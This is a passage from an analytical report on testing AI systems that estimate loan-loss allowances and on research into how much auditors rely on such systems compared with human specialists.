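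An accurate model can still estimate the wrong quantity. A model that predicts default within twelve months will produce an allowance that is far too low under CECL, which requires the allowance to cover expected lifetime losses. The auditor therefore has to establish what the system estimates before testing how accurately it does so.

The next step is to examine the system's assumptions. The PCAOB standard directs auditors to assumptions that have a large effect when changed slightly, are open to bias or cannot be observed. It also requires auditors to consider management's assumptions in combination, which is a useful check for a system's assumptions too. For example, a system might assume rising unemployment when it predicts defaults and rising house prices when it values collateral. Each assumption could be defensible, but unemployment and house prices rarely rise together.

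The auditor can find many faults by changing one input at a time. Halving the value of the collateral should raise the expected loss on a secured loan. If the expected loss does not change, the program may not be reading that field. If it falls, something is wrong with the method or the training data.

Vendors may not disclose how they built a model. The FRC accepts this and suggests that firms may rely on independent assurance instead. India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority, was stricter. Its July 2026 guidance told auditors not to rely on a vendor's accuracy claims without an evaluation by their own firm, according to Financial Express' *NFRA’s first tech guidance warns auditors of AI risks*.

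Repeatability is easier to test. A rule-based system or a frozen machine-learning model should give the same answer when the auditor enters the same facts twice, and a difference means the version, a setting or a data source has changed. Two people should also enter the same loan separately, because CFILE's users often got different reserves from identical rules.

A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The same loan file may therefore produce an allowance of $0.35 million in one run and $0.45 million in the next. The FRC suggests running a task several times and having a reviewer, or another model, select the best output or combine them. This works well for a summary of board minutes, but when the output is an amount, it lets the reviewer pick a convenient one.

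Suppose the model's answers average $0.4 million with a standard deviation of $0.05 million, and management has recorded $0.3 million. An auditor who runs the model five times and keeps the lowest answer will get about $0.34 million on average, if the answers are normally distributed. This removes more than half the difference from management's figure, even though no run was manipulated. The FRC's 2025 guidance lets the team judge whether to document each run or only the final one. For an estimate, documenting only the final run seems insufficient, because a reviewer could not tell whether the team had discarded others. The team can avoid selecting a favourable answer by fixing the number of runs, and the rule for combining them, before it starts.

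Averaging reduces random error. The average of 25 runs would have a standard deviation of only $0.01 million. But averaging doesn't correct a mistake that every run makes, such as missing a note on page 90 that the guarantee has expired. Setting the temperature to zero has the same limitation, since it makes the answers more consistent but no more accurate.

Language models need some tests that older systems did not. A tester can place a missed payment deep in a long loan file and check whether the output takes account of it, or check whether every figure the model cites appears in the file. In one of the FRC's worked examples, the firm includes deliberately ambiguous cases to see whether the tool refers them to a person as instructed. The output also depends on how the request is worded, so if audit teams write their own prompts, a central test with standard prompts gives less assurance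 about the answers they will get.

### Past loans with known outcomes

The most informative test is to run the system on old loans and compare its estimates with the bank's eventual losses. The tester has to remove anything the bank learned after the date of the estimate. If the file for a December 2022 estimate included a liquidator's letter from March 2023, for example, almost any system would appear accurate.

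This is harder to prevent with a language model, because its training text may include news of the borrower's collapse. The tester can remove names and identifying details, or use loans whose outcomes became known only after the model's training ended.

The PCAOB standard treats later events as evidence about an estimate only to the extent that they reflect conditions at the date of the estimate. If a fire destroys a borrower's only warehouse in February, the default that follows does not show that the December allowance was too low. Such events matter less across several hundred loans, unless one of them, such as a recession, hits many borrowers at once.

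#### Agreement with experts

When outcomes are missing, developers often measure how closely a system agrees with experienced auditors. This is weaker evidence, because the auditors can be wrong and a system that copies them will make the same mistakes.

Testing a system by how often it agrees with an expert can favor the less accurate system. Suppose that ten of 100 loans of $1 million turn out to need an allowance of $300,000 each, so the correct total is $3 million. An experienced partner identifies seven of the ten and raises no false alarms. A system that copies the partner perfectly agrees on all 100 loans but misses the same three, so it understates the allowance by $900,000. A system that finds all ten agrees with the partner on only 97. An auditor can detect the first system's error only by comparing its output with the loans' outcomes.

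The partner and the system can also agree because both started from management's numbers. For a patent that nobody will ever sell, expert opinion may be the best available test. It can show that the system applies a method the profession accepts, but not that the method gives the right values.

#### High scores and the few bad loans

Outcomes can also mislead if the tester reduces them to a single score. The table shows three invented systems tested on the same 100 loans. Each system proposes $300,000 for every loan it classifies as bad.

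| System | Bad loans found | Good loans wrongly flagged | Correct answers | Total allowance (correct: $3.0 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: never proposes an allowance | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | $0 |
| B: cautious about flagging | 6 of 10 | 4 of 90 | 92% | $3.0 million |
| C: quick to flag | 9 of 10 | 12 of 90 | 87% | $6.3 million |

System A scores 90% even though it is useless, because 90 of the 100 loans need no allowance. CFILE's field test had the same problem, since most of its loans needed no reserve. System B has the highest score but misses four of the ten bad loans. Its total is exactly right only because four false alarms cancel the four misses. A test that compared portfolio totals would not detect these errors, and the following year the errors might all be in the same direction and no longer cancel.

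System C has the lowest score and is the worst of the three for setting the allowance, since an auditor who adopted its total would record more than twice the correct amount. But it is the best of the three for choosing which loan files to read, because an auditor who read the 21 files it selects would find nine of the ten bad loans. This is a practical reason for the FRC's view that the required confidence depends on how the auditor uses the output.

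The small number of bad loans also limits what the test can show. System B found six out of ten, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88% (a 95% confidence interval). Even a system that found all ten might miss about a quarter of bad loans in the long run. To estimate a detection rate near 60% to within ten percentage points, a tester would need roughly 90 bad loans, or about 900 loans in total if one in ten is bad. A bank with a few dozen large commercial loans does not have that many, so the developer has to pool data from several banks, which again raises the question of how well the data fit the bank's own loans.

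Real loans also differ in size. Missing one bad loan of $20 million can do more damage than missing ten of $1 million. A useful test report therefore gives the overall score, the number of bad loans missed, their total value and the results by type of loan.

### Evidence from insurers' claims

The best-known test of machine learning on accounting estimates comes from insurance, where there is plenty of data on outcomes. At year end, a car insurer has to estimate what it will pay on claims from the policies it sold that year. It then pays the claims over several years, and anyone with its reports can compare the estimate with the payments.

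Ding, Lev and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning improves accounting estimates*, compared machine-learning estimates with those reported by managers of property and casualty insurers, judging both against the losses that eventually materialised. The machine-learning estimates were more accurate in four of the five lines of insurance. In *Machine Learning to the Rescue* (Advisor Perspectives, 2018), Lev wrote that the models do better because they systematically account for more factors than managers do, such as the state of the economy, and have no motive to manipulate the result.

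Managers with a bonus at stake can bias an estimate even when a model produces it, because they choose some of the data the model uses. For example, if an insurer is slow to record new claims, a model that relies on recorded claims will underestimate what the insurer owes.

Jeremy Bertomeu's published discussion of the study, *Machine learning improves accounting*, raises a different difficulty. The algorithm picks the estimate that makes its expected error as small as possible. The manager picks the estimate *g* that maximises

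E[V(g, r) | h]

where *r* is the amount eventually paid, *h* is what the manager knows and *V* is whatever the manager is trying to achieve. If V rewards only accuracy, the comparison measures skill. If V also includes a bonus, or a habit of caution, the manager may lose the contest while estimating quite competently.

This objection is weaker for an auditor than it first appears, because an auditor wants to find estimates that have drifted toward management's interests. But the algorithm's output also depends on the target it was trained to meet. The $10 million loan discussed earlier has a 20% chance of losing $1 million, so its expected loss, which the accounting rules require, is $0.2 million. A model trained to minimise the average absolute error would do best by predicting zero, since zero is exactly right four times out of five. Training it to minimise the average squared error would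 lead it to predict $0.2 million. An auditor should ask which error measure the developer used, because a model can score well on the wrong one by leaving possible losses out of its estimates.

Becker and Schölzel (2025) later reached a similar result to the insurance study. In *Warranty Provisions*, they used internal data from a large European manufacturer to predict its spending on warranty repairs, and their models consistently did better than the company's own estimates. Ding and colleagues expected such techniques to help auditors as well as managers. Both the insurance and warranty studies deal with estimates that produce large numbers of claims and a clear final cost. They are good evidence for using such models on similar items, probably including consumer loans, but much weaker evidence for a handful of large corporate loans or a patent.

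### Changes since approval

A test result applies to the version the firm tested. In the FRC's 2025 review, most firms recertified a tool only when it changed, and generally relied on the tool's owner to notice when a change required recertification. Two firms asked owners to confirm each year whether anything significant had changed. One required recertification at least every three years, even if the tool had not changed.

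A time limit like this is useful because a frozen model can go out of date when lending conditions change. Suppose a model gives each of 200 loans a 5% chance of default, so the bank should expect about 10 defaults. If 19 borrowers default, chance is a poor explanation, because 19 or more defaults would occur less than 1% of the time if the model were right and defaults were independent. The model may have been trained on years of low interest rates. Because defaults take time to appear, an earlier sign is a shift in the inputs, such as a growing share of borrowers whose debts exceed any in the training data.

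A firm can detect changes in the tool itself by keeping a fixed set of test loans and running them again after each update. If the resulting amounts change and nobody can explain why, the auditor can no longer rely much on the earlier approval. The firm should not share the test loans with the developers, who could otherwise tune the system to them.

A tool can also change between a team's preliminary work and the year end. The PCAOB standard addresses this for pricing services, which are companies that sell valuations of securities. An auditor who assesses one during the year has to consider whether its valuation process has changed by the period end. The same check makes sense for a model that grades loans.

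Some vendors update their models continuously and give no version numbers. In that case, the FRC expects the firm to document how it makes sure the tool remains suitable. The team can probably check this most directly by rerunning the test loans on the day it produces its estimate.

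## Weighing the output against management's figure

After testing a system, a firm has some idea how large the system's errors are. The engagement team then has to decide how much the system's figure should change its own view, and how much of the difference between that figure and management's to ask management to correct.

### The most accurate weight

Suppose the errors in an auditor's estimates of a bank's allowance have a standard deviation of $10 million, and the errors in a system's estimates have a standard deviation of $5 million. Neither set of estimates is biased, and the errors are independent. The error variances are 100 and 25, so the most accurate weighted average puts a weight of 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8 on the system's estimate. If the auditor's figure is $40 million and the system's is $50 million, that average is $48 million.

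When the errors are correlated, the weight on the system becomes

(A² − rAS) ÷ (A² + S² − 2rAS)

where A and S are the standard deviations of the auditor's and the system's errors and r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, this gives (100 − 25) ÷ (125 − 50) = 1, so the auditor should simply adopt the system's figure. In this case the auditor's error is, on average, the system's error plus some extra noise, and the auditor's figure adds no information. An auditor who reads the same loan file as the system may be close to this position. One who has visited the borrower's half-empty factory is not, because the system has no record of the visit.

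The table shows the standard deviation of the combined error, in millions of dollars, for different weights.

| Weight on the system | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Splitting the difference here is less accurate than adopting the system's figure outright. Giving the system's figure too little weight also adds more error than giving it too much. When errors are independent, moving the weight from 0.8 to 1 adds about $0.5 million to the typical error, while moving it from 0.8 to 0.25 adds about $3.1 million.

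Averaging does not remove an error that both figures share, as with repeated runs of a language model. Suppose the auditor and the system both use appraisals from the bank that are too high, and each figure is therefore $6 million too low on average. Any weighted average of the two is also $6 million too low on average. The figures may agree closely, which makes them look more reliable than they are. The auditor can correct this error only by testing the appraisals or finding other evidence of the collateral's value.

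Auditors often have no figure of their own and are weighing the system's figure against management's. Management's figure may have small random errors but a consistent bias. The auditor can still use the formula for independent errors by replacing management's error variance with its mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. If both figures are unbiased and their errors have a standard deviation of $5 million, they should get equal weight. If management's figure also averages $10 million too low, its mean squared error is 25 + 100 = 125, and the unbiased system's figure should get a weight of 125 ÷ 150, or about 0.83.

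An audit adjustment does not have to match this average, since the auditor is deciding whether management's figure is reasonable. If the evidence supports any allowance between $45 million and $55 million and management has recorded $40 million, a $5 million correction brings it into the range. If the system's figure is $50 million, the auditor has moved only halfway to it without making a mistake. This matters for the experiments below, which measure reliance by the size of the adjustment.

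### The same evidence from a specialist and from a system

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found that auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence contradicting management's figure came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist, particularly when management had used relatively objective inputs. The detailed figures below come from the working paper by Joe, Commerford and colleagues (2019), *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, and may differ from those in the published article.

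The participants were 170 audit seniors, averaging about four years' experience, from the four largest accounting networks. Each played the auditor in charge of a fictional client, Heartland National Bank. The audit firm's own loan grades suggested that the bank's allowance was too low and its earnings were overstated by $28 million.

The dispute was about the value of collateral. Property prices had risen quickly, so both sides agreed that the old appraisals should be raised. The audit firm had looked at three indices of commercial property prices, while management had looked only at the two most aggressive, which gave higher values and a smaller allowance. Management was confident in its method and preferred not to make an adjustment.

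Joe and colleagues varied two features of the case. One was the source of the audit firm's loan grades. Some participants read that internal valuation specialists had produced the grades, and others read that a proprietary AI system called Amadeus had. The method and reports were the same for both sources. Both groups also read that the firm considered the source reasonably accurate and had approved it as audit evidence.

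The other feature was how management had updated the collateral values. In the structured version, the bank applied monthly price changes for each property type and city. An office building in Indianapolis, for example, went up by 0.8%, 0.7% and 0.8% in the last three months of the year, so a September appraisal of $10 million became about $10.23 million. In the less structured version, loan officers and credit analysts decided whether each appraisal was out of date. They usually updated it with a broker's opinion or their own research. Management's values were the same in both versions.

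The table gives the average adjustment each group proposed, with its share of the $28 million in brackets.

| Management's process | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | $19.81 million (71%) | $11.20 million (40%) |
| Less structured | $22.13 million (79%) | $19.94 million (71%) |

When management's process was structured, replacing the specialists with the system cut the average adjustment by $8.61 million, or 43%. If management had recorded these adjustments, $16.8 million of the possible overstatement would have remained with the system, compared with $8.2 million with the specialists. When the process was less structured, the difference was $2.19 million, which could easily be due to chance.

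Auditors within the same group varied widely in their adjustments. The reported standard errors imply a standard deviation of about $10 million within a group, so an average of $11.20 million does not mean that most auditors settled near 40% of the gap.

### Why a structured process persuades

Joe and colleagues explained the pattern with a relative-weighting theory from psychology. When people have two conflicting pieces of information, making one more persuasive increases its weight and reduces the weight of the other. In a simple version of the theory, the share of the gap that the auditor corrects is

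strength of the firm's evidence ÷ (strength of the firm's evidence + strength of management's evidence)

For auditors with evidence from human specialists, the share fell from 79% to 71% when management's process became structured. In the formula, this means management's evidence became about 1.6 times as strong. The same increase would lower the share for auditors with evidence from the system from 71% to 61%, which corresponds to a proposed adjustment of about $17 million. They proposed $11.20 million on average. A fixed discount on the system's evidence therefore doesn't fully explain the averages, but the averages are too imprecise to rule it out.

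Joe and colleagues also proposed that persuasive features of management's evidence count for more when the opposing evidence comes from an algorithm. Participants' ratings fit this idea. Auditors rated management's evidence more highly when management had used a structured process, whether the firm's evidence came from people or from the system. But the link between higher ratings and smaller adjustments was stronger among auditors who had the system's evidence. Joe and colleagues concluded that the source of the firm's evidence changed how auditors used management's evidence rather than how they saw it. However, participants filled in the questionnaire after proposing an adjustment, so some may have rated the evidence in a way that justified their decision.

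Auditors have good reason to like a structured process, because it is easier to check. An auditor can look up the Indianapolis index and repeat the multiplication, but this does not test whether management chose the right indices. Replacing one index would change the collateral value of every loan, so management had as much room to influence the total as in the less structured version.

A similar preference may exist outside the laboratory. For their warranty study, Becker and Schölzel also interviewed people about why companies keep poor estimation models. The interviews suggested that one reason was that auditors prefer continuity in the process.

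### How well the finding holds up

The study has two findings, one more secure than the other. First, auditors gave less weight to the system than to human specialists when management's process was structured. Second, this difference was larger than the one under a less structured process. The second finding rests on the $6.42 million gap between the two differences, $8.61 million and $2.19 million.

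Joe and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.02 for that gap. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. They used a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which counts both directions, would give about 0.05. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the standard errors runs from about $0.1 million to $12.8 million, so the true gap could be very small.

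The result also depends on excluding some participants. Joe and colleagues received 199 complete responses from auditors with enough experience, but dropped 29 people who incorrectly answered questions about the source of the evidence or management's method. With all 199 included, the p-value for the gap rises to 0.16, even with a one-tailed test.

Joe and colleagues dropped auditors who missed the main facts, which is defensible because they add noise, but the losses were uneven. The study lost 12 of the 47 auditors who saw the system's evidence and a structured process, compared with 3 of the 50 who saw specialists' evidence and a less structured one. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but removing a quarter of one group afterwards can undo this. The auditors who remained may have been more careful readers, or more sceptical of AI.

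The direction of the first finding holds even under extreme assumptions about the dropped auditors. If all 12 dropped from the group with the system and the structured process had proposed the full $28 million, and the five dropped from the matching specialist group had proposed nothing, the averages would be $15.5 million for the system group and $17.7 million for the specialist group. Auditors would still give the system less weight, although chance could explain a difference of that size.

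#### Dislike of algorithms or doubt about their accuracy

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) uses a formal model to separate two possible sources of algorithm aversion. People may believe that algorithms are less able than humans, or they may dislike relying on algorithms even when they believe the two are equally able. Good test results should change the minds of people who doubt an algorithm's ability, but may not change the minds of those who dislike relying on it.

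Auditors in Joe and colleagues' experiment agreed about equally that their firm regarded the specialists or the system as credible, with averages of 5.92 and 5.61 out of 7. But those who received the system's evidence were more concerned about its knowledge and expertise. When Joe and colleagues adjusted for these concerns and for how objective participants thought the source was, the gap between the two differences remained significant on their one-tailed test (p = 0.04). They concluded that credibility did not drive the results.

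This conclusion is too strong for the overall difference between the specialists and the system. After the adjustment, the source explained about 65% less of the variation in proposed amounts, so much of the lower weight on the system was associated with doubts about its ability. These doubts may have been reasonable, since only 4% of participants had worked with AI on an audit and the case gave them no error rates, only the firm's statement that the predictions were "reasonably accurate".

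Auditors may also have doubted that the system's evidence would persuade management. Participants thought management was less likely to accept an adjustment based mainly on the system than one based on specialists. Controlling for this belief did not change the study's conclusions either.

#### An invented bank with no known losses

Auditors gave different weights to the same evidence, but the case had no correct allowance, so the results cannot show which group was closer to the truth. The auditors who adopted 71% of the specialists' correction may have trusted the specialists too much. Management chose only the two most aggressive indices, which suggests that a large adjustment was appropriate but does not establish that $19.81 million was better than $11.20 million.

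The setting was also simpler than an audit. Participants couldn't ask the specialists a question, request a new appraisal or discuss the dispute with a partner. Senior leaders at one participating firm told the researchers that seniors with this experience could recommend adjustments and that partners would probably consider them. A real dispute over $28 million would go to someone above the senior, and a partner might restore the part of the adjustment the senior had given up.

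The effect might also change with experience. Auditors may become more comfortable with a system after using it for several years, but more use could reduce their reliance on it, because any system that estimates loan losses will make visible mistakes. Joe and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than they were.

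### Learning and fixed algorithms

Auditors may also weigh systems differently depending on what they think a system can do. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found that people became less willing to rely on algorithms as uncertainty increased. They argued that people expect an algorithm to keep the same approach, while a human can change theirs. Ulla and Commerford used the patent valuation case to test whether the description of the algorithm made a difference.

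In the first experiment, 100 auditors with an average of 7.5 years' experience considered increasing the client's write-down by up to $10.5 million. Some read that the firm's system used fixed algorithms, and others read that it used algorithms that learn. Both groups saw the same figure from the system and read that the firm had approved it.

Ulla and Commerford varied measurement uncertainty by changing forecasts of natural gas prices over ten years, which indicated how much revenue the patent might earn. In the lower-uncertainty version, four sets of forecasts followed fairly steady paths. In the higher-uncertainty version, they fluctuated and diverged. The average forecast for each year was the same in both versions, so only the spread gave participants a reason to change their view.

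The second experiment measured the weight of advice among 145 business graduates recruited online. The table shows both sets of results and also gives the adjustments as a share of $10.5 million.

| Participants and uncertainty | Fixed algorithm | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors, lower | $6.73 million (64%) | $5.74 million (55%) |
| Auditors, higher | $4.97 million (47%) | $6.59 million (63%) |
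| Business graduates, lower | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Business graduates, higher | 0.63 | 0.75 |

In both experiments, people relied more on the learning algorithm than on the fixed one when uncertainty was higher, and showed no clear preference when it was lower. Higher uncertainty mainly reduced auditors' reliance on the fixed algorithm, whereas it increased business graduates' reliance on the learning one and left their reliance on the fixed one almost unchanged. Ulla and Commerford suggest that the graduates felt some ownership of their own estimates and gave them up only when the system seemed particularly well suited to the task. The graduates' answers indicated that higher uncertainty raised their trust in the learning algorithm but not in the fixed one.

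The statistical support is modest. The test of whether uncertainty changed the preference gave a one-tailed p-value of 0.04 for both the auditors and the graduates. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.09 and 0.07, respectively. Ulla and Commerford also dropped 22 of the 122 auditors, who had spent more than 15 minutes on one screen, and 35 graduates, who had finished in less than nine minutes. Because both experiments found an effect in the same direction, the result is more credible than it would be from either alone.

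The two experiments show that auditors distinguish between kinds of algorithm, and that a short description is enough to make them do so. In Gies Business' *Study* (2025), an article from the University of Illinois' business school, Ulla drew the practical conclusion that how a firm describes a system's capabilities can significantly influence how users perceive and rely on it. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so they do not show whether adaptability removes algorithm aversion.

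A description of a system is weak evidence of its accuracy, though. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify giving a system less weight. If uncertainty doubled the standard deviations in the first example, to $20 million for the auditor and $10 million for the system, the best weight on the system would still be 0.8. The weight should fall only if the system's errors grow faster than the auditor's. That could happen to a fixed model after the market changes, and a learning model might then do better once it has new data. But no model can learn from gas prices ten years ahead, and one that adjusts quickly may follow temporary movements. Participants had no error record showing which system was more accurate in such conditions.

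Ulla and Commerford published the study in *The Accounting Review* in 2025, with "Estimation Uncertainty" replacing "Measurement Uncertainty" in the title. The numbers here come from their December 2023 working paper.

### Replications and contrary results

The closest replication shares an author with the original. Commerford and Holman gave 98 audit managers evidence that an insurer had understated its reserve for claims by $28 million. When the evidence came with a brief explanation, managers proposed smaller adjustments if its source was an AI system rather than a human specialist. With a more detailed explanation, the difference disappeared. This extends the original finding to more senior auditors and another type of estimate, but only for brief explanations.

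*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the discount also depends on how auditors feel about their own skills. It describes two experiments with highly experienced auditors. Participants ranked their professional skills, and most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and data analytics and IT near the bottom. They then wrote about the importance of either their strongest or their weakest skills.

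Next, the auditors assessed the discount rate management had used for a valuation. A lower rate makes future cash worth more today. For example, $10 million a year for ten years is worth about $61 million at 10% and $67 million at 8%. Management's rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist said so in every version of the case. Peecher and colleagues changed only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

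Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to advice that relied heavily on AI. They also considered the specialist less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice. In the second experiment, they gave it more weight than auditors in a neutral condition did.

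Peecher and colleagues interpret the discount as self-protection. In their theory, as summarised by Gies Business (2026), a firm's heavy emphasis on AI skills threatens auditors who feel weak in them, and these auditors respond by discounting good advice. The abstract of the academic article, *Coping with changing skill requirements*, reports that auditors who felt inadequate in digital skills were more defensive towards AI-reliant advice.

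Part of this reaction may be caution rather than defensiveness, because auditors who have just thought about their weak data skills may realise they can't judge how the specialist used AI. But caution does not easily explain why they also thought less of the specialist. Auditors also learn nothing new about the AI by writing about financial reporting expertise, so a discount that disappears after this exercise was probably not based on evidence about the AI's accuracy.

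Unlike in the original design, a human specialist gave the advice in every case, and AI was only one of the specialist's tools. If auditors discount this advice too, a firm can't avoid the problem just by having a person present the system's figure.

Outside auditing, the evidence for algorithm aversion is mixed. Antoniou's own experiment found none. Participants read that five answers to economic questions came from human economists or from AI chatbots, then judged whether the answers were correct. They did not systematically favour the answers attributed to humans, whether the questions were objective or subjective. Antoniou registered the plan in advance, which left less room to choose an analysis that gives a striking result.

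This is good evidence that people don't always give an answer less weight because a machine produced it. But it is weaker evidence about audits, because the participants were not auditors and had no client pressing for a different answer. Joe and colleagues found little difference between human and system evidence when management's case looked weaker, so a task with no opposing case may lack the conditions that lead people to give system evidence less weight.

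Antoniou's review also includes results from finance. Germann and Merkle (2023) paid people according to their choices and found no strong preference for human over algorithmic investment managers. Participants mainly looked at the returns. Other researchers have found that people favour algorithmic advice. The Wisconsin School of Business reports that financial managers at audit clients using AI accepted more of the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from an AI system.

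People in Germann and Merkle's experiment could see returns, but auditors in the loan and patent cases had no record of past errors. Antoniou also cites Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), who found that people were more willing to rely on an algorithm when they had information about its performance, though they still used it less than its performance justified. A similar test for auditors could use old consumer loans or insurance claims whose final cost is known. Researchers could give auditors the system's past errors, calculate the most accurate weight, and measure how far each auditor's weight is above or below it.

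## Explanations, user input and the auditor's own skills

A record of a system's past errors is the most direct guide to how far an auditor should rely on it, but for many estimates nobody has such a record. Audit firms can still influence reliance by explaining the system's output, letting auditors choose some of its inputs, or trying to change how auditors feel about their own skills. Researchers have tested all three approaches, usually by measuring whether auditors moved closer to the system's figure. Moving closer improves the audit only if that figure is better than the one the auditor would otherwise have accepted.

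### What a system can explain

Researchers distinguish three kinds of explanation that an expert system can give. A trace lists the facts and rules that led to the conclusion. A justification gives the reasoning behind a rule. A strategy explanation describes the system's overall plan, such as which questions it addresses first and why.

Suppose a system recommends an allowance of 30% on an unsecured loan to a furniture maker. The borrower has $1 million in cash and receivables, $1.5 million of inventory and $2 million of debts due within a year. The explanations might look like this:

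- **Trace.** The quick ratio is 0.5, which counts as weak. The current ratio is 1.25 and falling. Under the system's rules, these facts make liquidity weak, and weak liquidity with no collateral leads to an allowance of 30%.
- **Justification.** The borrower can pay its debts on time only by selling furniture. If sales slow down, it will have to cut prices just when it most needs the cash, so a low quick ratio is a warning even when total current assets exceed the debts.
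- **Strategy.** The system looks for collateral first, because enough of it would settle the question. It then checks whether the borrower can pay this year's debts, and examines longer-term cash flow only if the answer is unclear.

Each explanation helps an auditor find a different kind of mistake. The auditor can use the trace to check the facts. If the borrower has refinanced $800,000 of its debts for five years, the ratios should be 0.83 and 2.08, and the conclusion may no longer hold. But the auditor can't judge from a trace, which is what CFILE's rule display offered, whether the rule itself is sensible.

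The justification lets the auditor judge whether the reasoning fits this borrower. It fits badly if a hotel chain has already signed a contract to buy all the furniture. The strategy explanation is the most useful for finding omissions. Here, it shows the auditor that the system's questions did not cover missed payments.

### Which explanations persuade auditors

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested all three kinds of explanation on twenty practising auditors, ten experts and ten novices. The auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for audit work, and the researchers measured how much each kind of explanation changed the auditors' belief in those conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications had the largest effect.

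This result is plausible because a trace mostly repeats facts the auditor already has, while a justification adds an argument. But each group had only ten people, too few to learn much about how experts and novices differ.

It also measured belief in the conclusions, not the ability to tell good ones from bad. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In such fields a good reason may be the best evidence available, but a convincing wrong reason is also hard to catch. The justification for the furniture maker would sound just as sensible for a supermarket, even though supermarkets often operate safely with low ratios because they sell their stock within days and pay suppliers later. An auditor who knew little about retailing might become more confident in an unnecessary allowance.

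*The explanation facility and the explanation effect* reports the less intuitive finding that considering a negative explanation raised 41 practising auditors' agreement with the expert system, while considering a positive one did not. In psychology, the explanation effect is the known tendency of people to find something more likely after explaining why it might be true.

A firm that adds explanations to encourage scrutiny may therefore get more agreement instead. One possible reason is that auditors who find a possible objection weak feel they have checked the conclusion, when they may have checked only the objection they were shown. As with Ye and Johnson's experiment, more agreement is not necessarily bad, since the system may be right.

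The invented example below shows why the distinction matters. A system assesses 100 loans. When the auditor does not accept its answer, they rely on their own reading of the file, which is right 60% of the time. The table gives the number of correct final answers.

| How the auditor responds | System right on 80 loans | System right on 50 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts half of its answers, right or wrong | 70 | 55 |
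| Accepts 70% of its answers, right or wrong | 74 | 53 |
| Accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones | 85 | 69 |

An explanation that moves the auditor from the first row to the second only makes the system more persuasive, which helps a little with the good system and does slight harm with the poor one. An explanation that moves the auditor to the third row helps much more with both systems, because the auditor can tell which answers to reject. A study that reports only the acceptance rate cannot distinguish the second row from the third, for which the rates with the good system are 70% and 78%.

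### Brief and detailed explanations

Commerford and Holman tested whether more detail would make auditors pay less attention to the source of advice (a person or a program). They relied on the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people who are willing and able to think carefully about a message judge it by its content, while others use shortcuts, such as who sent it. A brief memo gives the auditor little content to think about, so the source should matter more.

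The 98 audit managers in their experiment reviewed a car insurer's reserve for claims. The insurer's management expected people to travel 16% less than in the past, because habits such as working from home would outlast the pandemic. The audit firm's specialists, or its AI system, predicted a drop of only 10%. More travel means more accidents, so the firm's estimate of the reserve was $588 million, compared with management's $560 million.

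Every manager received a memo outlining the method and assumptions behind the firm's estimate. For half of them, the memo also covered the specific factors behind the travel forecast. The table shows the average adjustment each group proposed, with its share of the $28 million gap in brackets.

| Source of the firm's estimate | Brief explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $19.20 million (69%) | $15.74 million (56%) |
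| AI system | $12.76 million (46%) | $16.66 million (60%) |

Detailed memos removed the difference between the two sources, but greater reliance on the system explained only part of the change. Managers proposed $3.90 million more when the system's memo was detailed and $3.46 million less when the specialists' memo was detailed. The average across both sources rose only slightly, from $15.98 million to $16.20 million.

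Commerford and Holman had predicted the drop for human specialists. They argued that auditors tend to accept a specialist's advice without examining it, and that a fuller explanation gives them more to criticise. They cite Kadous, Koonce and Towry (2005), who concluded that adding details to a proposal can make it less persuasive by inviting criticism. Auditors start out doubting a system's advice, and a fuller explanation can make them more comfortable with it.

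#### How strong the evidence is

The strongest finding is the $6.44 million difference between the two groups that read a brief memo (one-tailed p = 0.02). The evidence that detail changed anything is weaker, because the increase for the system (one-tailed p = 0.10) and the decrease for the specialists (one-tailed p = 0.13) could each easily be due to chance.

Commerford and Holman also say that a test of the whole pattern strongly supports their predictions. But this test weights the group with the specialists' brief memo +1, the group with the system's brief memo −1 and both groups with detailed memos 0, so it largely repeats the comparison of the brief memos. A second test found that the other two groups did not depart noticeably from the predicted pattern, which is reassuring but is not direct evidence of a change.

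A more direct measure is the change in the gap between specialists and system, which shrank by $7.36 million when the memo was detailed. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, calculated here from the published test, runs from about −$1.2 million to $15.9 million, so the true effect could be large or there could be none.

#### More thought or more comfort

Commerford and Holman conclude that managers with a detailed memo judged the evidence itself. These managers spent longer on the case, reported a better understanding of the specialist's process, and used more words such as "how" and "what" when they justified their adjustments, which Commerford and Holman take as signs of more careful thinking. The one-tailed p-values range from 0.06 to 0.09.

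The word count is weak evidence. Such words made up 1.25% of the text with a detailed memo and 0.91% with a brief one. In an answer of average length, 82 words, that is about one word compared with three quarters of a word. Commerford and Holman's own example of an answer rich in these words recommends the full adjustment because the firm's valuation group specialises in such estimates. The manager who wrote it was relying on who gave the advice, which is the shortcut that careful thinking was supposed to replace.

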